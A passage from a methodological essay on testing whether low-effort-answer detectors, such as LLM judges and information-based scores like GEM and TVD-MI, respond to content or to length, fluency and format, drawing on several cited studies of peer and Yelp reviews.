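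The search finds patterns in the data but does not show whether a model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava had no reward model to test on RewardBench 2, but they ran a causal check on natural language inference with BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from the late 2010s. The search had reduced 625 candidate patterns to ten. For each of the ten, GPT-4o made minimal edits that removed the pattern without changing the correct label, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the label still held. A pattern counted as one that the classifier uses if the edits caused a statistically significant drop of more than 3 percentage points in the classifier's probability for the associated label.

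BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The six included a length cue, a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as its premise. Removing it lowered the probability of the label "neutral" by about 11 points. The three patterns on which the models differ are the best evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a cue present in its training data. One of them is a premise with a word such as "is" or "there" followed by a hypothesis with "no" or "none". It has an odds ratio of 5.39 in both models' training data. When GPT-4o edited it out, BERT's predictions shifted but RoBERTa's hardly changed.

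The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed the check for both models. This failure may well be due to the small sample, so it doesn't prove that strong cues can go unused. Only 27 edited examples were available, and the average shift of 7.4 points was about the same as for several patterns that passed.

Before making the edits, builders of low-effort tests can run a check that takes less work. Ravuru and Srivastava first took only examples where a pattern is present but the label is not the one it suggests, and tested whether the classifier still tended to predict the suggested label. For low effort, the equivalent is to compute the detector's AUC on only those pairs in which the degraded answer is longer than the good one. If the AUC drops sharply on those pairs, the detector probably depends on length. This check is only a screen, though, since all ten patterns passed it for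 both models but the edits confirmed only six for RoBERTa.

A single edit often removed several patterns at once, so the measured shift is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half of them from a second dataset on toxic comments, and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The whole run cost less than $10 in model fees.

### What a weak correlation with length can hide

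Researchers often dismiss length as an explanation by reporting that it correlates only weakly with the score. Robertson and Koyejo found correlations below 0.4 and concluded that their scores measure more than verbosity. But one of their low-effort conditions is far shorter than all the others. Its ultra-concise summaries average 15.2 words, while the faithful ones average 105.7. We can easily calculate the correlation to expect if length alone caused the low scores in such a condition.

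Imagine 29 conditions with equally many answers. In 28 of them the average length is the same, and in the last one it is 90 words lower. The pooled standard deviation of length within conditions is 30 words. The detector lowers the score of the answers in the short condition by two standard deviations purely because they are so short, and it ignores the smaller differences in length among all the others. Let p be 1/29, so that p(1 − p) is 0.0333, and measure scores in units of their standard deviation within a condition. Then:

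- covariance of length and score = 0.0333 × 90 × 2 = 5.99
- standard deviation of length = √(30² + 0.0333 × 90²) = 34.2
- standard deviation of score = √(1 + 0.0333 × 2²) = 1.065
- correlation = 5.99 / (34.2 × 1.065) = 0.16

The correlation is far below 0.4, yet this detector would separate the short condition from any other with an AUC of Φ(2/√2), or 0.92, without using content. Suppose the short condition is one of five low-effort conditions, as in the news experiment, and the detector performs at chance in telling the other four from good answers. Its AUC for the whole low-effort group would still be 0.58, which a reader would attribute to some sensitivity to effort.

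The correlation is so low because only one answer in 29 is affected, and ordinary variation in length among the rest dilutes the relationship. If half the answers were short, the same detector would produce a correlation of 0.59. The correlation therefore depends on the mix of conditions as much as on the detector, so no fixed threshold such as 0.4 has a general meaning.

The example relies on a penalty that applies only to very short answers. If the detector instead subtracted the same amount for every missing word, length and score would also be correlated within each condition, and the pooled correlation would be about 0.71. A correlation below 0.4 is therefore evidence against a steady length effect of that size, but it doesn't rule out a penalty that starts suddenly at very short lengths. The sudden penalty is arguably the more natural worry, because a judge has little reason to treat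 a 90-word summary differently from a 120-word one, but more reason to treat a 15-word summary differently.

The correlation can't rule out length as the explanation for Robertson and Koyejo's results, but none of this shows that length is the explanation. A breakdown by condition would be much more informative. Length is the likely reason if the ultra-concise summaries score far below the faithful ones and the four wordier low-effort conditions don't, but not if all five score well below.

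### Regression and length bands

A regression estimates the gap between good and degraded answers of the same length. The usual form is

score = a + b × degraded + c × length + error,

where "degraded" is 1 for a degraded answer and 0 for a good one, and b is the gap that remains after the adjustment. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, show how much an adjustment for length can change a result. They had five open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters answer questions from the AskReddit forum and compared the answers with people's replies. All five models had the same instruction to stay under 50 words, but their averages ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words. One measure of similarity, BERTScore precision, appeared to rank the models, with a d of up to 0.63 between two of them. Once Krishnappa and colleagues had removed the part of the score that length predicts, the largest d was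 0.09.

Good and degraded answers often overlap too little in length to give a reliable estimate of b. If every good answer has more than 100 words and every degraded one has fewer than 60, there are no answers of equal length to compare, and b comes from extending a straight line across the gap. Some overlap helps, but the estimate may still be noisy. If two groups of equal size differ by 90 words in average length, with a standard deviation of 30 words within each group, group membership accounts for 69% of the variance in length. The standard error of b is then about 1.8 times as large as it would be if the average lengths were equal. A non-significant b in such data is weak evidence that the detector responds only to length.

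Sorting the answers into length bands and comparing good with degraded ones inside each band avoids assuming a straight-line relationship with length. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, did this for 16,447 requests for advice from public chat logs. They had grouped the prompts by phrasing, and one group of 1,852 prompts was typically long but had few concrete requirements. Chatbots gave a direct answer to 19% of these, compared with 67% in a baseline group. The chatbots may have struggled with long prompts, since token count alone identifies prompts in this group with an AUC of 0.87.

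The gap remained in all five length bands, ranging from 29.6 to 48.1 percentage points. Even among prompts of 3 to 14 tokens, the rates were 25.2% and 72.6%. A surface cue can thus predict group membership well without being the reason the group differs. This is the strongest argument against rejecting a detector just because its cue-only baseline is high.

But the bands are rather wide. One runs from 96 to 309 tokens and the longest has no upper limit, so prompts in the same band can still differ a lot in length. The longest band also contains only 46 baseline prompts. The outcome measure is less reliable than the length control, because a language model decided which replies were direct answers. When two people coded a sample of 55 replies, one found the same large gap but the other found almost none (92% and 93%).

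Baek and colleagues found that a logistic regression on several surface features identified the group with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for token count alone. Adding features doesn't always make a baseline stronger, so a builder should report the best single cue next to the combined classifier.

With degraded answers, she can compute the detector's AUC inside each band and list how many good and degraded answers each band contains. This method doesn't work if the answers were degraded by truncating them at a fixed number of characters, because all the truncated answers fall into one band, which may contain few good answers.

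### Equal lengths by cutting or shuffling

Cutting all texts to the same length is the crudest way to control for length. It worked well in Żatuchin's comparison of tone between two chatbots, where it removed nearly all of an apparent difference. In a test of low-effort detection, however, it can remove the difference in quality that the detector is meant to find. If the degraded answers are the first 800 characters of the good ones, cutting the good ones to 800 characters makes each pair identical, and every detector scores 0.5. If the degraded answers were made by deleting every other sentence, the detector compares the first half of a review with alternate sentences from the whole of it. The two contain about the same amount of information, so a perfect detector should have no strong preference.

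Shuffling is a neater solution because it gives the bad set exactly the same lengths as the good set. Krishnappa and colleagues paired every question with the answer to a different question, using each answer once. Both sets therefore contain the same texts, so a baseline given only the answer has an AUC of exactly 0.5, whatever features it uses. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts' meaning, separated real from shuffled pairs with a d of about 2, compared with about 0.8 for BERTScore precision.

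Length could still matter through the pairing, for instance if long answers tend to go with questions that attract long replies. To check this, Krishnappa and colleagues regressed the gap between real and shuffled scores on the lengths of the answers and replies. Across 210 regressions, length typically explained about 3% of the variation in the gap, but 10% for BERTScore precision.

The drawback of shuffling is that a shuffled answer is on the wrong topic. A detector can reject it without measuring how much work went into it, so shuffling tests for relevance, not effort. Swapping reviews only between papers on closely related topics makes the test harder, but the reviews used as bad examples are still careful reviews of other papers.

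Robertson and Koyejo's TVD-MI scores how well a critic can tell real pairs from shuffled ones. Within a single condition, the shuffling gives some protection against the effects of length, but that protection is lost when they compare scores across conditions. A 15-word summary gives the critic few details to match, so the score may fall because the summary is short. This would be a flaw only if the missing words carried no information.

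### When the adjustment removes real signal

A review's length depends partly on how much information it contains. Suppose that reviews consist only of criticisms, that each criticism takes 40 words, and that a detector gives one point per criticism without counting words. A careless reviewer who omits two criticisms writes 80 fewer words and scores two points lower. The regression above would then give c as 1/40 of a point per word and b as exactly zero. The usual reading of that result is that the detector measures only length, even though it measures content perfectly.

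This mistake is called over-control, adjusting for something that carries part of the effect. Real reviews also contain padding, so the relation is never that tight, but the error is in the same direction. Some of the drop from 0.63 to 0.09 in the Reddit data could in principle be over-control, if the terser models also gave better or worse answers. Krishnappa and colleagues attribute the drop to length alone. Scores from three LLM judges also differed only weakly between the five models, which supports their explanation.

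Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, encountered this problem when scoring empathy. In Gemma 2, an open model from 2024, one direction in the internal activations is associated with conveying an understanding of the other person's experience. When Jisun removed that direction, both an LLM judge and a trained classifier scored the model's replies lower for understanding. Adjusting for length removed most of the judge's drop, but the classifier's drop remained. The classifier uses only the first 64 tokens of a text, which limits how much length can affect its scores.

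Jisun aptly calls the drop in the judge's scores "length-mediated". The adjustment shows that the drop went together with shorter replies, but it can't show whether the judge was wrong. If the intervention made the replies shorter, and the shorter replies conveyed less understanding, the judge was right to mark them down.

Ravuru and Srivastava report a more drastic case from film reviews. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" are associated with the positive or negative label, with an average odds ratio of about 5, so the search flags them as possible shortcuts. Yet when GPT-4o removed them and kept the opinion, BERT's predictions barely changed. Ravuru and Srivastava then corrected for these words anyway. One method, which erases every linear trace of a feature from the model's internal representation, reduced accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22%. People use these words to express opinions, so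 the erasure also removed much of the opinion. The other seven methods stayed within half a point of the original accuracy. All these results come from a single training run.

The unadjusted gap can overstate a detector's ability and the adjusted gap can understate it, so a builder should report both. When both are large, length is unlikely to be the main explanation. When the gap disappears after adjustment, further analysis of the same answers won't show why. Finding out requires new answers that have lost information but kept their length, which length-matched degradation is designed to produce.

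## Removing the surface difference while keeping the loss of information

To make a length-matched degraded answer, a researcher has to add words back without restoring the lost information. Xu and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o fill the gaps in their halved reviews, and they tested their detectors on both the gapped and the refilled reviews.

### Scoring each review before and after

Xu and colleagues randomly selected 300 papers from ICLR 2023 and took three human reviews of each. One review was the candidate to be scored, and the other two were references. They scored each candidate against the references, then scored a degraded version of it against the same references.

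The three detectors that matter most here are the GPT-4o judge, which does not get the references, and two versions of their information-based score. Llama-3.1 8B computes both versions after GPT-4o has rewritten the reviews into one plain format. The basic version, GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information), does not use the paper. GEM-S adds the paper's abstract to the prompt, so repeating the abstract should not raise a review's score.

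| Detector | Sentences deleted | Deleted and refilled | Share of d that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | d = 1.290 (AUC 0.82) | d = 0.417 (AUC 0.62) | 32% |
| GEM | d = 0.401 (AUC 0.61) | d = 0.308 (AUC 0.59) | 77% |
| GEM-S | d = 0.409 (AUC 0.61) | d = 0.206 (AUC 0.56) | 50% |

When GPT-4o filled the gaps in the halved reviews, the judge's d fell by about two thirds, GEM's by about a quarter and GEM-S's by half. Most of the judge's result on the halved reviews therefore depended on something that refilling repairs. The judge still had the highest d of the three on the refilled reviews. The experiment shows that testing with deleted sentences greatly overstates how well the judge notices missing content, but it doesn't show that the judge is worse at this than GEM.

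The AUCs are converted from the paper's d values with the formula Φ(d/√2), which assumes roughly normal scores. The formula doesn't require equal spreads here, because Xu and colleagues average the two variances to get the pooled standard deviation. The normal assumption is less reliable for a judge that gives marks out of ten, since many reviews will tie, so the judge's AUCs could easily be off by a few hundredths.

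For someone who screens reviews, the change is larger than it looks from the AUCs. If a conference set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of intact reviews, the judge would catch about 50% of the halved reviews but only 19% of the refilled ones, assuming the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. GEM would catch about 19% of the halved reviews and 17% of the refilled ones. None of these detectors is accurate enough to justify accusing an individual reviewer.

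Comparing each review with its own refilled copy makes the results look better. Xu and colleagues presumably used the change within each review, because their 95% confidence intervals extend only about 0.05 either side of d, whereas two unrelated groups of 300 reviews would give about 0.16. If the intervals come from 300 such changes, and the changes are roughly normal, the judge scored about 81% of originals above their own refilled copies, compared with 76% for GEM and 69% for GEM-S. If they come from 600 pairs of candidate and reference, the figures are 73%, 69% and 63%.

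Xu and colleagues claim in their conference slides that only GEM and GEM-S showed significant score decreases after degradation. This is true only if a detector must respond to all three of their degradation methods, which produced halved reviews, refilled reviews, and reviews written from the abstract. The judge's scores also fell significantly on both halved and refilled reviews, and by more than GEM's.

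### Why the lost part is not all shortcut

Refilling changes more than length and fluency, so the judge's fall from 1.290 to 0.417 may not be due to surface cues alone.

GPT-4o may have restored some of the lost information by guessing it. For example, a reviewer might have written that all the experiments use one small image dataset, then asked for results on a larger one in a sentence that was deleted. If GPT-4o fills the gap with "A broader evaluation would be welcome", it follows the instruction to add nothing significant but still makes much the same request. The judge would then raise its score in response to content, because the review again includes a constructive suggestion. GPT-4o may even have been trained on some of these reviews, since ICLR publishes them.

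Guessing can't explain away the change in GEM so easily. GPT-4o wrote each refilled review from the version with gaps, without seeing the paper, so by the data processing inequality the refilled reviews can't carry more information about the references, on average, than the reviews with gaps. An exact measure of mutual information would already count whatever a reader could guess from the remaining sentences, so its average score would fall at least as far for the refilled reviews as for those with gaps. GEM's fall was about a quarter smaller for the refilled reviews. This is probably because Llama-3.1 8B doesn't infer the missing content until GPT-4o writes it out, or because it responds to the number of points in the list. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o summarises a choppy review less completely than a smooth one in the rewriting step.

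Refilling also adds GPT-4o's style to up to half of the sentences, and the judge is also GPT-4o. In a separate test, the judge's average score rose by 0.187 standard deviations when GPT-4o only reworded the reviews. If the refilled reviews gained that full amount, the judge's d without it would be about 0.60 instead of 0.417. That would still be less than half of 1.290, so a bias toward GPT-4o's own style explains only a small part of the fall in d.

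The lengths may not match either. Xu and colleagues describe the refilled reviews as similar in length to the originals, but the prompt sets no length for the new sentences. Another of their measures, BARTScore precision, gives the probability of the candidate given the reference. It rose by 0.627 standard deviations after deletion, as expected if it sums log probabilities, since a shorter text has fewer terms. After refilling, it was still 0.317 standard deviations above the originals. The refilled reviews must therefore be somewhat shorter than the originals or easier for a language model to predict, and bland filler probably is easier to predict. A cue-only baseline trained on the refilled reviews might still do quite well.

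A judge may be right to mark down a review with missing links between sentences, since authors get less out of a review they can't follow. But this sensitivity is of little use for detecting low effort, because careless reviewers don't leave out every second sentence.

A better control would replace the same alternate sentences with GPT-4o paraphrases instead of filler. Half of each review would then be GPT-4o prose in both sets, the lengths would be close, and only one set would have lost information. The d between the paraphrased and refilled reviews would measure the response to missing content with much less interference from style. This would require one more GPT-4o call per review. Because the filler may restore some deleted points by guessing, the builder could also have someone compare it with the deleted sentences and count the restored points.

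### The same test with other data and models

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Yelp reviews of 300 restaurants. They also reran it twice on the ICLR reviews, with a different change to GEM each time. In one rerun, Llama-3.2 90B rewrote the reviews in a plain format instead of GPT-4o. In the other, they used reviews of 1,000 other papers from the same conference to fine-tune the small Llama model that supplies the probabilities.

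| Detector and data | d, deleted | d, deleted and refilled | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, Yelp | 1.245 | 0.466 | 37% |
| GEM, Yelp | 0.386 | 0.238 | 62% |
| GEM-S, Yelp | 0.361 | 0.195 | 54% |
| GEM, ICLR, rewriting by Llama | 0.566 | 0.317 | 56% |
| GEM-S, ICLR, rewriting by Llama | 0.549 | 0.205 | 37% |
| GEM, ICLR, fine-tuned | 0.155 | 0.135 | 87% |
| GEM-S, ICLR, fine-tuned | 0.192 | 0.099 | 52% |

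The judge's loss on Yelp is large and almost the same as on ICLR, so the result probably doesn't depend on the conventions of peer review. But the comparison covers only one judge, GPT-4o from 2024, with one prompt per dataset. A judge built on a current model could behave differently, so it would be worth rerunning the comparison before relying on one.

The rerun with Llama shows how a halved review can mislead. Xu and colleagues point out that GEM did even better on sentence deletion when Llama did the rewriting (0.566 instead of 0.401). But the values for refilled reviews hardly moved, from 0.308 to 0.317 for GEM and from 0.206 to 0.205 for GEM-S. The gain disappears when the gaps are filled, which suggests that the Llama version is more sensitive to gaps, not to missing criticism. With this version, GEM-S keeps only 37% of its d, the same share as the judge on Yelp. Information-based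 scores aren't inherently immune to surface cues, and how much those cues affect them depends partly on the model that does the rewriting.

Fine-tuning cut GEM's d sharply on both kinds of degraded review. Xu and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to subjective tasks, because two reviewers of the same paper often disagree. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on thousands of ICLR reviews can already predict their format, so seeing one review does little to improve its prediction of the next one's format. If part of the original GEM's response came from shared conventions, fine-tuning should shrink it. The published figures fit both explanations.

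An obvious comparison is GEM without the rewriting step, which Xu and colleagues report as GEM-raw. However, its results for the three degradation methods are identical, including the confidence intervals, to its results for three unrelated tests (rewording and padding). One set is almost certainly a copying error, so neither is safe to use until someone corrects it.

### Fluent reviews from the abstract alone

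Refilled reviews are still half human-written and perhaps a little bland. To remove fluency as a cue altogether, Xu and colleagues used the reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstract alone.

The judge scored the fake reviews 0.715 standard deviations above the human reviews (d = −0.715, AUC about 0.31), so it would rank a random fake above a random human review roughly two times out of three. At the threshold that flags 10% of human reviews, it would flag about 2% of the fakes. GEM scored the fakes only slightly lower than the human reviews (d = 0.191, AUC 0.55). GEM-S separated the two better (d = 0.566, AUC 0.66).

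The judge had the full paper and instructions to look for specific references to it. It could have checked the fake reviews against the paper, but apparently it either didn't or gave the results little weight. Its other criteria are easier to meet from an abstract. A review with four reasons to accept, four to reject and sub-points under each looks thorough and constructive even if the reviewer hasn't read the experiments.

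Robertson and Koyejo found something similar with a GPT-4o-mini judge that was also given the paper. The judge preferred real ICLR reviews to the other kinds of review less often (a win rate of 0.436) than it preferred reviews that GPT-4o-mini wrote from deliberately skimpy notes (0.539) or careful GPT-4o-mini reviews (0.698).

A review written from the abstract alone can report a flaw in the proofs or experiments only by luck. Such a review may be pleasant to read, but a judge that rewards it for that is measuring something other than effort. The review may still be useful, since human reviewers skim too, and a tidy list of plausible objections may help an author more than three curt sentences from an expert. In a survey that Lu and colleagues cite, more than 80% of participants found GPT-generated feedback more useful than that of at least some human reviewers, but the model that produced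 this feedback had access to the paper.

GEM's preference for the human reviews could reflect style, because the references are also human-written and may share habits with them that machine-written reviews lack. A benchmark in the same paper makes this less likely. Several large models that read the full papers got higher average scores than the human reviewers on both GEM and GEM-S, so machine authorship alone doesn't lower the score. Xu and colleagues think those models did well by repeating strengths and weaknesses that the reviewed papers' authors state themselves, which human reviewers often leave out. When a summary of these statements was added to the prompt, the human reviewers scored highest.

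The theory also provides a check that takes almost no extra work. Claude wrote each fake from the abstract alone, so once we know the abstract, the fake adds no information about what a reviewer of the full paper will write, unless Claude remembered something about the paper from training. The fake's true score on GEM-S is therefore zero on average. A builder can compute the average GEM-S of abstract-only reviews directly. If it is well above zero, the language model is raising scores for style or for guesses that it failed to make from the abstract itself. The size of this error is more informative than d because it doesn't depend on the quality of the human reviews.

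GEM's small advantage on these fakes depends on which model does the rewriting. Its d was only 0.078 with Llama and 0.043 with the fine-tuned model, and the second value isn't significantly different from zero. GEM-S had a higher d with both models, at 0.327 and 0.355. Because GEM-S conditions on the abstract, it is clearly the better version for detecting reviews by people who read no further than that.

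On Yelp, where there are no abstracts, the reviews swapped in from other restaurants are also written by people, so machine style does not affect the scores. GEM had a d of 0.516, and the judge had 0.204. GEM-S, which had the restaurant's categories in its prompt, had 0.283. A restaurant has no full text to check a review against, so the judge's low score is weaker evidence against it than it looks. If the judge had little information about the restaurant, it had no good way to detect the swap.

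### Human, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviews

Lu and colleagues had earlier compared human reviews with reviews that a machine wrote from the full paper. They used human reviews from ICLR 2020, reasonably assuming that language models had written hardly any of them. One of their examples shows the kind of difference a detector has to find. The reviewed paper is about how to initialise a neural network that learns symmetric functions. The human reviewer leans towards rejection because the learning problem is already solved, and names the textbook exercise that solves it. GPT-4 praises the theory, writes that the experiments "could be expanded", and recommends more complex architectures. Its review reads more smoothly, but much of its advice would suit any theory paper.

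Lu and colleagues' two scores, GPPM and GSPPM, are forerunners of GEM and GEM-S. GSPPM includes the abstract in the prompt. They used Llama-2 70B to compute the probabilities and GPT-4 to rewrite the reviews into a standard format. In each of 500 draws, they picked a paper and two of its human reviews, scored one against the other, then replaced the scored review with one by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The table gives the average fall in the score. The conversion in the last column assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which fits the bell-shaped curves in the paper.

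| Score | Replacement written by | Average fall | Standard deviation of the fall | Human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPPM | GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% of draws |
| GPPM | GPT-4 | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% of draws |
| GSPPM | GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% of draws |
| GSPPM | GPT-4 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% of draws |

All four decreases are statistically significant, and the human reviews rank first on both scores, followed by GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. Fluency can't explain this order, because a detector that rewarded fluent prose would presumably have ranked the human reviews last. The abstract helps most against GPT-4, raising the share from 56% to 64%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of superficial information in machine-written reviews that the abstract already contains.

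The p-values are somewhat too small, however, because the draws aren't independent. Lu and colleagues drew 500 times from only 300 papers, so many papers came up more than once. This hardly matters for GPT-3.5, but it makes GPPM's result for GPT-4 (p = 0.0008) less certain than it looks.

Lu and colleagues make a bigger assumption when they treat the three sources as three levels of effort. Nobody rated the reviews. They assumed that human experts write better reviews than GPT-4, and GPT-4 better ones than GPT-3.5, and counted the method as successful when its scores matched that order. They also did not instruct either model to write low-effort reviews, and the human reviews come from the same source as the references. In a later benchmark by Xu and colleagues, several models beat the average human reviewer, which suggests that the order depends as much on the models chosen as on any general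 gap between people and machines.

Lu and colleagues also tested a form of deletion that avoids broken sentences but still leaves a difference in length. They had the reviews rewritten as lists of separate judgments, then deleted every other item. Each item stands alone, so the shortened list has no dangling references. GPPM's average score still fell, although its result on Yelp was weak. In some of the Yelp tests, close to half of the reviews scored higher after degradation than before.

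### One template for careful and careless reviews

Robertson and Koyejo removed format as a cue by having GPT-4o-mini turn its notes on each paper into a review with a fixed template. The template has the four headings of the ICLR form and three ratings from 1 to 5. They used 100 papers from ICLR 2023. The briefest notes were limited to two or three sentences per section.

The news summaries in their study had no such second step. The table compares the two tasks on the judge's win rate and on TVD-MI, a score for how well a critic recognises answers to the same task.

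| Score | News, faithful | News, low effort | Reviews, faithful | Reviews, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 0.702 | 0.386 | 0.901 | 0.894 |
| Judge with the source text | 0.876 | 0.355 | 0.698 | 0.539 |
| Judge without the source text | 0.832 | 0.370 | 0.909 | 0.777 |

TVD-MI has a gap of 0.316 on news and 0.007 on reviews. The judge's gap also shrinks, from 0.521 to 0.159, but the judge can still distinguish the low-effort reviews after the template is applied. Fewer details or fewer words would be enough to produce the remaining gap. It may not reflect a lack of insight into the paper, because the gap is nearly the same (0.132) when the judge isn't given the paper.

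The low-effort conditions aren't equally severe in the two tasks. The neighboring rows of results are named after single prompts, so "low effort" may refer to one prompt rather than the average of five. In that case, the news summaries came from a prompt asking for a generic summary that would fit many articles, and the reviews came from the brief notes. A generic summary gives the critic almost nothing to match, while two or three sentences per section are enough to identify a paper. Part of the gap between 0.386 and 0.894 would then come from differences in what information was lost, rather than in how well the template hid the loss.

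For single pairs of reviews, TVD-MI had the highest AUC, at 0.544. A mutual-information score from token probabilities reached 0.484, the judge given the paper 0.483 and GPPM 0.417. Eight of the 13 problematic conditions deliberately distort the paper, so these figures don't isolate the detection of low effort. TVD-MI scored 0.758 on reviews that misrepresent the paper's method, so it responded to at least one kind of distortion.

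The comparison point of 0.5 is also doubtful. Robertson and Koyejo list the real ICLR review as one of four faithful conditions, alongside three by GPT-4o-mini. If the AUCs follow that list, a human review appears in half of the pairs that should score high and a quarter of the pairs that should score low. Suppose a score is unaffected by effort but always rates a human review and a machine review as less alike than two machine reviews. A high pair then beats a low pair with probability ½ × ¼ = 0.125, and they tie with probability ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = 0.5. Since ties count half, the AUC is 0.375. GPPM's 0.417 may therefore come from a detector that is sensitive to authorship and slightly sensitive to content, rather than one that tends to score bad reviews higher.

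TVD-MI does seem to depend on who wrote the review. The human reviews averaged 0.818, below even the low-effort ones at 0.894. Nearly all the other reviews in the pool came from GPT-4o-mini, so reviews that resemble its writing score higher. Xu and colleagues warn that their own score has the same problem, because GPT-4o would look like the best reviewer if every reviewer submitted text it had written.

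### Compression or template

Robertson and Koyejo attribute the poor results for reviews to compression. A review is about a twentieth as long as the paper. They argue that when an answer leaves out that much, careful and careless answers become hard to tell apart. Across their ten datasets, d first rises and then falls as the compression ratio grows. For TVD-MI, a quadratic curve explains 67% of the variance between datasets and peaks at a ratio of about 11 to 1.

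The falling side of this curve depends on a single dataset, the ICLR reviews, which are compressed 20.2 to 1. The next most compressed dataset is XSum, a set of very short news summaries, at 18.5 to 1. TVD-MI has a d of 6.69 and an AUC of 0.767 on XSum, compared with 1.82 and 0.544 on the reviews. Reddit stories, at 16.1 to 1, have the highest values of all ten datasets (7.23 and 0.772). Such a large drop between 18.5 and 20.2 is hard to explain by compression alone. The low values on the left side of the curve come from the two translation datasets, so the whole curve may reflect differences between translating, summarising and reviewing.

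The compression ratio is also a poor guide to how much an answer can contain. A twentieth of a conference paper is still a few hundred words, which leaves room for plenty of specific criticism, whereas an XSum summary is far shorter.

More importantly, faithful and low-effort reviews both have TVD-MI scores around 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. Robertson and Koyejo suggest that extreme compression makes answers too noisy to compare, but noise would stop the critic from recognising when two reviews are of the same paper, which would pull the scores towards zero. The critic recognises nearly all of these pairs, so careful reviews have almost no room to score higher.

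The template could produce this ceiling because it opens with a summary of the paper. Even a careless review therefore states the topic and main contribution, which is enough to distinguish it from a review of a different paper. The template also removed differences in length and layout that may have helped the detectors on news. On the evidence so far, the template and the easy comparison together are a better explanation than compression. But the study used the template for every review and for no other task, so the evidence for this explanation is circumstantial.

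Separating the explanations would take a fairly small experiment with three additions to the original design:

- Write the reviews directly, without notes or template, at the same length as before. If low-effort reviews now score well below faithful ones on TVD-MI, compression wasn't the obstacle.
- Put the news task through notes and a fixed template. If the gap of 0.316 largely disappears at a compression ratio of 13.8 to 1, the template is enough to remove it.
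- Keep the template but use papers of about half the length, which brings the ratio close to the supposed optimum of 11 to 1. If compression is to blame, the gap should open up again with the template still in place.

In all three, the critic should also score shuffled pairs from closely related papers, so that a shared topic is not enough for a high score. The real ICLR reviews should be a separate group. The test also requires counting the paper-specific facts and criticisms in the notes and in the finished reviews. If the template removes the gap while the careless reviews still contain far fewer of these points, the detector was relying on format. If the counts are equal, there was no loss of information left to detect.

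## Changing the surface while keeping the content

The reverse of length-matched degradation is to keep an answer's information the same and change its length, wording or layout. A detector that responds only to content should give the altered answer the same score. If the average score rises (score inflation), anyone can get a better score without doing more work. The detector may also get worse at telling good answers from bad ones (loss of discrimination).

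Either can happen without the other. If rewording adds half a point to every score, the average rises but the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUC. If stray characters in the text make the scores noisier, the AUC falls even though the average may not move. For normally distributed scores whose spread stays the same,

AUC = Φ((d + gain of good answers − gain of bad answers)/√2),

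with both gains in standard deviations. Discrimination therefore depends on the difference between the two gains, while a test for inflation usually measures only one of them.

### A trial with human evaluators

Human readers also reward padding. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, report a randomised trial from the 2022 round of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They padded ten reviews of ten papers by hand, raising the average length from 268 to 755 words. They repeated the review form's headings as opening sentences, copied the summary into other sections, spelled out the answers to multiple-choice questions and pasted in the paper's abstract.

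The evaluators were 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee reviewers) from the same conference who had not handled these papers. Each received either a padded or an original review at random and scored its quality from 1 to 7, without knowing that the trial was about length. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. A padded review outscored its original with probability 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69), counting ties as half, which makes the figure comparable to an AUC. Meta-reviewers were about as susceptible to padding as reviewers, at 0.61 compared with 0.65.

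A gap of 0.56 points is large for this scale. Using a separate, much larger set of evaluations, Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much scores vary because of the reviews themselves rather than because of lenient or erratic evaluators. That variation has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so padding raised scores by nearly three quarters of a standard deviation in estimated quality. If quality is normally distributed, that would move an average review above roughly 77% of the others. The comparison is rough because length probably influenced scores in the larger set too.

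The evaluators also rated four criteria on five-point scales. The score for coverage rose most, by 0.83 points, and the score for understanding rose least, by 0.25. The gain in coverage may be partly reasonable, since a review with the abstract pasted in mentions more of the paper. The gains in substantiation (0.31) and constructiveness (0.37) are harder to defend, because the padding contains no new evidence or advice.

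The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests, because the trial used only ten reviews and Goldberg and colleagues computed the interval by resampling the evaluators but not the reviews. The interval therefore leaves out variation from the choice of reviews. Still, the trial is a reason for caution when validating a detector against human ratings, since the detector may agree with the raters partly because both rate longer text more highly.

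### Rewording and padding for a judge and for GEM

Xu and colleagues modelled one of their tests on this trial. They added fixed opening statements, about 190 words in total, to the four sections of each ICLR review. The statements mostly explain what a section is for. Xu and colleagues call the added text meaningless, but it also includes a one-line summary by GPT-4o of two strengths and two weaknesses already in the review. The summary adds no information, though it may make the review's points easier to find.

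In two other tests, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 was told to reword each review, keeping its structure and content but fixing the grammar and making the language more natural. The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations. A positive number means the altered reviews scored higher. "Rewriting by Llama" again means Llama-3.2 90B did GEM's rewriting step instead of GPT-4o.

| Detector and data | Reworded by GPT-4o | Reworded by Llama 3.1 | Padded |
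|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, ICLR | +0.187 | +0.104 | +0.105 |
| GEM, ICLR | −0.058 | −0.107 | −0.063 |
| GEM-S, ICLR | −0.046 | −0.114 | −0.070 |
| GEM, ICLR, rewriting by Llama | −0.132 | +0.124 | +0.138 |
| GEM-S, ICLR, rewriting by Llama | −0.126 | +0.156 | +0.112 |
| LLM judge, Yelp | +0.300 | +0.453 | – |
| GEM, Yelp | +0.021 | +0.010 | – |
| GEM-S, Yelp | +0.020 | −0.012 | – |

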